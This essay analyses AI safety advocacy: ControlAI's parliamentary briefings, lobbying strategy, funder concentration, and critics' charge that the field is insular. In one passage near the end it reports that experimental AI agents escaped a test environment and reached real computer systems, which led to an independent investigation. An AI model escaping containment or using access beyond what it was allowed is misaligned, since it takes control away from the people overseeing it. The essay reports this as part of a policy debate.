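There is less evidence that ControlAI has won trust or influence in Washington. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has shared a draft ban with congressional offices from both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed their own ban, but theirs would also impose a wider moratorium on AI development until safety rules exist, while ControlAI's draft would let other AI development continue.

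The group has also endorsed a bipartisan House bill that would let regulators throttle or shut down a dangerous AI system. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists it alongside other safety groups, including ARI, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. The staff of these groups have very different backgrounds. But Lieu had signed a public statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began its campaign, so he probably needed little persuasion from anyone.

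### The British record

ControlAI's claim about insiders has more support in Britain, where it has worked longest. It had no contacts in Parliament when it started in the autumn of 2024. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the group had held 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 with legislators and the rest with staff only. The legislators came from both houses of Parliament and from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

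The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, she writes, because nobody wanted to go first. Steady briefings brought the total to between 40 and 50. After that, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. The total had passed 100 by February 2026 and, according to lgonza, was 125 by May 5.

ControlAI started with no network of insiders, but it built one and then relied on the people it had won over. A former aide might have reached the same point sooner by asking old colleagues for the first ten signatures. García Martínez wasn't a complete novice, since she had worked in policy consultancy and had a master's degree in philosophy and public policy.

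The acceleration García Martínez describes was in signatures, which supporters could gather from one another. Her own meetings did not speed up. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that she had briefed more than 70 legislators by mid-May 2025, which leaves at most about 55 for the next nine months. She may have had more follow-up work by then, and Parliament takes a long summer break.

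The statement is also easier to support than a ban. It mentions extinction but calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had already promised. About half of the legislators who were briefed and weren't already supporters signed. Of the 125 signers, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, so roughly 7% of the House of Commons had signed.

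lgonza compares this with eight other British campaigns and puts ControlAI at or near the top for speed of recruitment. The comparison comes from members of a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and the group could comment on the draft, both of which lgonza discloses.

One of the eight campaigns is evidence that political experience does help. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year, while ControlAI had about 46 after at least sixteen months. A wealthy Labour donor chaired the Pledge, and a former member of the party's governing committee directed it. But its leaders' connections don't fully explain its success, because 61% of the public already supported its cause before it launched.

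### What the briefings led to

In September 2026, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on building superintelligence, in a letter that ControlAI published. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Much of the letter's authority came from the signers' political experience, which ControlAI could use without hiring anyone who had it.

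The letter backed a bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour member, had introduced three days earlier. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would ban AI systems able to cause serious damage to national security by overriding or evading the authorities, and it would let the government monitor and restrict what developers need to build them.

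Writing a whole bill may not show much more influence than editing three, even though the Center for AI Policy never announced a sponsor for its own model bill. Sobel used a procedure that lets an ordinary member propose a law after a short speech, but the British government controls most of the time needed to pass one, and it said it opposed the bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged the bill unlikely to get much further than its second reading, which Parliament had set for November 13.

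In an earlier attempt in March, Sobel and ControlAI worked on an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let a minister shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven members from three parties sponsored it, but the government has since rejected the idea of a kill switch.

These setbacks reflect ControlAI's limited access to ministers. In disclosures covering late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The group has briefed staff in the prime minister's office, but most of its supporters can only put pressure on the government from outside. Hiring a former minister or senior civil servant might improve its access, though ministers could still refuse simply because they disagree with the group.

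### When political advice is wrong

Experience can also make advocates too cautious. When García Martínez first showed the statement to some parliamentary staff and members, who knew Parliament far better than she did, they all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 legislators later signed it.

Green-Lowe reports the opposite experience in Washington. When his staff mentioned a ban or pause on superintelligence, aides gave them "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. When they proposed mandatory safety audits, they were invited back and met with more senior people.

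The two accounts are compatible. British legislators accepted a frightening description of the problem when the request that came with it was mild, while American aides balked at a drastic request. The Center's audit proposal, which would have let officials block a new AI system, went well beyond the British statement. The aides' reaction may have changed since May 2025, because congressional offices are now circulating bans of their own.

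García Martínez attributes trust mainly to how advocates behave in meetings. She recommends admitting the limits of one's expertise, telling every party the same thing, and giving the legislator a specific next step. One member of Parliament interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem, and since then she has raised next steps earlier in the conversation. She also learned from a colleague to accept a legislator's offer of coffee even when time is short.

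A newcomer can learn all of this, though she says it takes practice. That suggests experience helps, but someone can get it by briefing legislators 140 times without ever having worked for one. She also says a member's party made less difference than she had expected. A Republican label may still help more in Congress than its equivalent would at Westminster.

### Professionals on multi-year funding

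Green-Lowe thinks donors should pay for professional advocates now and commit the money for several years. He argues that philosophers and computer scientists are the most likely to have a record of caring about AI safety but among the least likely to know how to work on Capitol Hill. The Center therefore hired some people with that record and others who knew Capitol Hill, and had them teach each other. On this view, the field can recruit people who already know the work and doesn't need to wait for senior politicians to join.

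Steady funding helps advocacy groups attract experienced people, who have other options. The Center already paid well below the market rate, and when it tried offering even less in 2024, it mostly attracted candidates with "serious and obvious problems". Steady funding also gives advocates time to build relationships with congressional offices. Green-Lowe thinks Congress may act only after a disaster, in which case advocates need to have those relationships already. A lobbyist whose grant runs out after a year may leave just as they start to be useful.

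Given the revolving-door research on departing senators, a five-year grant to employ a former aide may pay for two years of strong contacts and three of weaker ones. The former aide could make up for some of that loss by building relationships while working for the group.

ControlAI's results make the price of experienced lobbyists harder to justify. If junior staff can get about as many meetings, a donor might prefer to fund several of them and add an experienced lobbyist when there is a bill to negotiate. The junior staff would still need steady pay, so the case for multi-year grants is stronger than the case for hiring only professionals.

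Some safety advocates worry more that professionals will dilute the message. One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal complained that lobbyists in the field never say what they mean because they want to "get in the right rooms", and that nobody listens when it matters. The Center is a poor example, because it had Hill veterans and still talked openly about catastrophe. But its staff avoided asking for a ban after seeing how aides reacted, which is the kind of adjustment the commenter had in mind.

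Donors have reason to prefer short grants because a lobbyist's work is hard to judge from outside. Much of it is private, and a bad campaign can make an issue partisan or discredit other groups. Annual renewals give donors a regular chance to stop funding a group. If the Center's backers had made three-year commitments in 2024, when its reputation was good, its lobbyists would probably still have been working when Congress took up AI in earnest in 2026. But the backers would also have been committed to funding, for two more years, a group that much of the field had lost confidence in.

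## The charge of insularity, premise by premise

After donors turned down the Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe argued that they undervalued political work because most of them came from the same small world of academic-style research. Critics of AI safety make a similar complaint about the whole field, lobbyists included, and conclude that legislators shouldn't trust it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

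1. The advocacy groups draw their staff from one network.
2. They share funders.
3. This narrows what they notice and what they propose.
4. Legislators should therefore discount their advice.

### Insularity, self-interest and agreement

A group is insular when its staff, money and ideas come from such a small network that it seldom hears outside objections. That is different from a conflict of interest, where an adviser stands to gain from the advice. Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic gave him a conflict of interest, and funding people from a wider range of professions would not have removed it.

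The two problems also need different remedies. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the donors that rejected the Center, expects its managers to withdraw from decisions about romantic partners, and usually from those about employers, housemates and close friends. They only have to disclose weaker ties. These rules limit favoritism, but two researchers who know each other because they admire each other's papers can still recommend each other for grants.

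Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules for their own benefit, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). His accusation could be true of Anthropic even if safety groups hired from a wide range of professions.

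The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that companies trying to spread fear wouldn't discourage their own employees from talking about the danger. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company that wants regulation may also want to control what its staff say in public.

People can also agree because they have looked at the same evidence. To show that a group is insular, a critic has to show that it would be slow to discover its own mistakes.

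### Do the staff come from one network?

More than half of the 57 people listed on the staff pages had no recorded background in Congress, national security or effective altruism (EA), which suggests that staff don't share a common background. But leaders might be more alike than the people they hire, and leaders have more say over what a group asks for.

There are career records for ten people who founded or have led nine of the main groups. Gastfriend and Elmore have a documented past in EA. Carson, Stewart and Krovi came from Congress, Beall from the Pentagon, and Steinhauser and Kremer from the Tea Party. Green-Lowe was a lawyer and Revanur a high school student. More of the ten may have a past in EA, because people often leave it out of their biographies, but the leaders' backgrounds are still varied.

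The list does make the field look less insular than it is, because it includes Kremer and leaves out the Center for AI Safety staff who set up Humans First before she arrived. Krovi runs the political arm of a research organization that other people built. In both cases, people from AI safety research started the organization, and someone with political experience later became its public representative. The network is therefore easier to see among founders than among the people who visit Congress.

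The junior staff don't change this conclusion. Three people on ARI's August list had come from AI safety research bodies, and none of them led the organization.

### Do the groups share funders?

Many of them do. ARI began outside this funding network. Gastfriend told Matsakis in 2023 that he was paying for everything himself. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later made the $3 million grant. One of the funder's pages describes the grant as support for ARI, but elsewhere Open Philanthropy lists a $3 million, two-year grant to the Center for Responsible Innovation, ARI's sister organization. The matching terms suggest that this is the same grant. Giving to the sister organization limits how much of the money can pay for lobbying, but it does little to separate ARI from the donor, because Carson leads both organizations.

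ARI now reports money from philanthropies associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook, according to Roll Call. The Facebook founder is presumably Moskovitz. The eBay money suggests that ARI has at least one large donor outside the usual AI safety funders, but Roll Call gives no amounts, so it is unclear whether ARI could manage without either donor.

| Organization | Money on record | Tie to Coefficient Giving |
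|---|---|---|
| ARI | Gastfriend, then philanthropies tied to eBay and Facebook founders | Grant to its sister organization |
| Center for AI Safety | More than $12 million from Coefficient Giving | Direct |
| Future of Life Institute | Part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy by 2023 | Direct |
| Encode | Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | None direct on record |
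| Humans First | Loan from the Center for AI Safety | Through the lender |
| Center for AI Policy | Private donors | Application rejected |
| Public First Action | Anthropic and mostly anonymous donors | None on record |

The figure for the Center for AI Safety comes from The Dossier, which attributes it to NBC. The table shows one funder with ties to much of the field, though some groups have grown without its direct support.

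Public First Action depends on a different source, Anthropic. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the company's share of the group's $80 million at half, though the dates of the gifts suggest a lower figure. Anthropic's employees also give to candidates directly. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from them by the end of March 2026, totaling more than $880,000. The average donor gave more than $12,500, so there were about 70 donors at most.

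Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has itself argued that the field relies on too few donors. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) acknowledged that it and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, provided a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. It said other donors could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models made technical safety research more valuable, while a smaller fund was already paying for some of that work.

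It also said that advocates do better with donors who share their politics, so a conservative group benefits from conservative donors. Many of the funder's main grantees wanted no single donor to provide most of their money. The article was an appeal to people giving at least $250,000 a year, so stressing the gaps served its purpose. Even so, a dominant funder has little to gain from inventing blind spots of its own.

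One gap was political. Good Ventures had indicated that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy on AI. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team said other donors had money for such work, but promising proposals were scarce. A critic replied that few conservatives would start a group if they knew the largest donor might not support it. Both could be right, since people who doubt they'll get funding may never write a proposal.

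### Green-Lowe's census of grantmakers

Green-Lowe's 2025 census is the most detailed evidence that the field's donors have similar backgrounds. He looked up the public biographies and LinkedIn profiles of people who evaluate AI safety grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is linked to Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He believed these five funders accounted for the vast majority of money in the field.

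To count as a political expert, someone needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including a job that involved persuading people to take a political position. Research on AI policy didn't count. He gave half credit for about two to four years of advocacy and 15% for about a year of internships or side projects.

| Background | Entries | Counted as political experts | Counted as researchers |
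|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Borderline | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Incidental political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

The result was 3.8 researchers for every political expert. The ratio depends heavily on the five borderline entries, which included jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. Counting all five as political experts would lower it to 2.2, and counting all five as researchers would raise it to 8.6. Green-Lowe also put a few recent graduates in the research column, which raises the ratio a little, but no reasonable recount would put political experts in the majority.

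He found nobody working on AI safety grants who had made grants at a traditional foundation. A few had worked for ordinary charities, including one who had spent a decade in a senior fundraising job. Carl Robichaud of Longview had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years. He worked on a different cause at Longview, but its AI staff could still have asked him how an older foundation does things.

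Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the result. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy had praised the Center's policy ideas but doubted its political skill, and he could use the census to reply that the people judging him had little political experience themselves. But anyone can check his sources, and he asked readers to send corrections.

His explanation of the numbers is less certain. He thinks researchers prefer to fund other researchers, which would explain why the field has about three researchers for every advocate. But the donors may have first decided that research was more useful and then hired people who could judge it. Tax law may also play a part, since Open Philanthropy cited the treatment of gifts to 501(c)(4) groups in its letter as one reason money for them was scarce.

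### What the funders answered

Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders a week before publishing. Several corrected factual errors, but he says none explained why they had so few political experts. One grant manager objected that complaining in public would make such people harder to recruit.

Another argued against publishing numerical targets because, if donors paid for meetings with Congress, groups would fill their calendars with aides who had nothing to do with AI. Green-Lowe replied that a scoring sheet could also measure the quality of meetings, and that a donor could overrule a silly score. He had spent five years using written scores to run grant competitions for homeless services.

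A Long-Term Future Fund manager said that no functional fund anywhere used formal criteria, but the foundations' published scoring sheets contradict this. The manager also said the fund deliberately chose people with different principles. The second point is a better answer to the charge of insularity, but people with different principles can still all lack lobbying experience.

One defender of Open Philanthropy thought Green-Lowe was asking too much of a small staff. Its relevant teams had only about ten people in total, who already had to meet many other requirements and regularly consulted outsiders in Washington. Green-Lowe replied that many of these outsiders were think tank researchers or first-time congressional fellows. Staff also didn't have to record why they rejected an outsider's advice, so they could give more weight to a friend with one year in Congress than to a stranger with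 twenty.

Open Philanthropy itself warned in 2016 that its approach could leave decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others’ views". It had started to respond by the time the census appeared. It hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist in June.

### Do the groups think alike?

The groups' proposals differ a great deal, which would be surprising if shared staff and money had narrowed their thinking. PauseAI US wants to halt the training of the most powerful models, while ControlAI would ban superintelligence and let other development continue. The Center for AI Policy proposed permits for large models, and Encode won a California law that relies mainly on disclosure. A developer could comply fully with Encode's law and still train the models that PauseAI US wants to stop.

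They also disagree about how to talk to legislators. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the Center was blurring the difference between unreliable AI products and human extinction to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which the Center had openly warned of extinction. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, encouraged people to say so loudly if they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but thought that most concrete progress had come from years of work behind the scenes.

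The groups share the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should act before it does. This shared belief is weak evidence of insularity because people who don't hold it have no reason to join, just as people who think cigarettes are safe have no reason to work for an anti-smoking charity.

A better test is whether the groups change course when outsiders object, and they sometimes do. Encode backed a bill without compulsory audits after the governor vetoed one that had them, and the Center for AI Policy redesigned its proposed regulator after aides asked where in the government it would sit. But these objections were about remedies. Neither group changed its view of how dangerous AI is, which is the question an insular field would be most likely to get wrong without noticing.

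So shared networks have probably narrowed what donors fund more than what advocates propose. The Center's closure shows that narrower funding can also narrow the range of proposals, since a group that loses its funding stops proposing anything.

### When an argument's origin matters

Even a completely insular group can be right. If a bill makes companies publish their safety plans, a legislator can read the bill and ask lawyers what it would do, and the answer doesn't depend on who the drafter's friends are. Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy.

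Some claims are much harder to check. An aide can't find out in an afternoon how likely a future AI system is to escape human control, so the office has to rely partly on the people making the claim. It then matters whether several advisers reached their views independently.

Suppose a legislator thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each group is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the odds to 3 to 1, and three independent endorsements raise them to 27 to 1. If the second and third groups are only repeating the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1. Most real cases fall between these extremes. Insularity is therefore a reason to give less weight to the number of groups that agree, but it doesn't make the first group's evidence worthless.

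The same problem affects outside investigations. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to real computer systems. METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research published the first independent investigation in August. The Stanford Review notes that METR's founder started an EA student society in 2015 and that one of the investigators used to work at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds Redwood.

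A legislator who used that report to check Encode's warnings would get a second opinion that was less independent than it seemed. But the basic facts came from OpenAI, which had commercial reasons to play them down. The shared background is therefore more a reason to question the investigators' judgments about what the incident meant than to question whether it happened.

Matsakis drew a more modest conclusion than most critics, writing in 2023 that lawmakers also needed to hear from people "outside this bubble". A lawmaker's office can do that without discounting anyone, by asking an advocate to name their best-informed opponent and then calling that person.

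### Who makes the charge

When Matsakis wrote, the main complaint was that fears about superintelligence distracted Congress from harms AI was already causing. People who work on bias or privacy also have an interest in making this complaint, since they compete with safety groups for the same hearings. ARI and Encode have partly answered it by taking up children's safety, though a group can add a subject without giving it much staff time.

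Since 2025, the loudest critics have been officials, investors and political committees that want lighter regulation. Sacks, a technology investor, left his White House job in March 2026 and has continued his criticism on his podcast. He concedes that loss of control and mass unemployment are legitimate concerns but thinks Anthropic exaggerates them. Vice President JD Vance has asked why the largest AI companies want the government to regulate them, according to The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*. The article describes a "mutually credentialed" circle of people and companies trying to control AI. That is a complaint about insularity, but the article also warns of a cartel, which would be a form of regulatory capture.

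Leading the Future makes a similar argument. Its spokesman warned against handing America's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The super PAC's donors stand to gain from lighter rules, since Andreessen and Horowitz's firm alone has billions of dollars invested in AI companies. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, told Scripps News that the donors were "a really small group of people".

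Some of the criticism online may come from the same source. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, linked Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, to an account called "Doomers are dumb" and to a supposed AI skeptic it argued with. Johnston runs a watchdog group that investigates the industry, so he isn't neutral either. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that he also caught the nonprofit paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future said an outside vendor had used that service without its knowledge.

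The Stanford Review's investigation makes the broadest version of the charge, that effective altruists used the Hugging Face incident to orchestrate a campaign for slower AI development. Its evidence includes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted the warning, and Encode's Nathan Calvin was one of three people who shared the post within 15 minutes.

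This shows that Coxon had arranged publicity and that people in AI safety were paying attention. Planning an interview is normal for someone who wants a resignation noticed, and it doesn't show that anyone directed him. The article is better supported when it lists the groups' overlapping friendships, employers and donors. These ties are real, and some of the groups don't mention them in their own publicity.

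### Has the charge changed a vote or a race?

The strongest possible example of the insularity charge swaying voters is Alex Bores's defeat in New York. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups" it funds were trying to send Bores to Congress, according to the Associated Press's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). Groups partly funded by Anthropic had by then spent more than $10 million on Bores, so Vlasto had a point about the money. But he was alleging industry influence, not insularity, and nothing shows that the accusation swayed voters. Leading the Future planned to run advertisements about issues such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI, and the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

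The winning side also lost some support because of the race. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October and said he wouldn't give again, according to NDTV Profit.

The charge hasn't kept safety proposals off Congress's agenda. Before the election, Senate leaders from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, who had called for a pause in frontier AI development, then won a Senate seat in Michigan.

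Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, is as central to the supposed network as almost anyone. He used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, he went to Washington to meet one representative. By his account, quoted by Zvi, about six members came through the room, asking questions such as how much time was left.

The charge has had a clearer effect on the advocates themselves. Humans First dropped its progressive wing, apparently partly because critics had attacked the group as a front for effective altruists.
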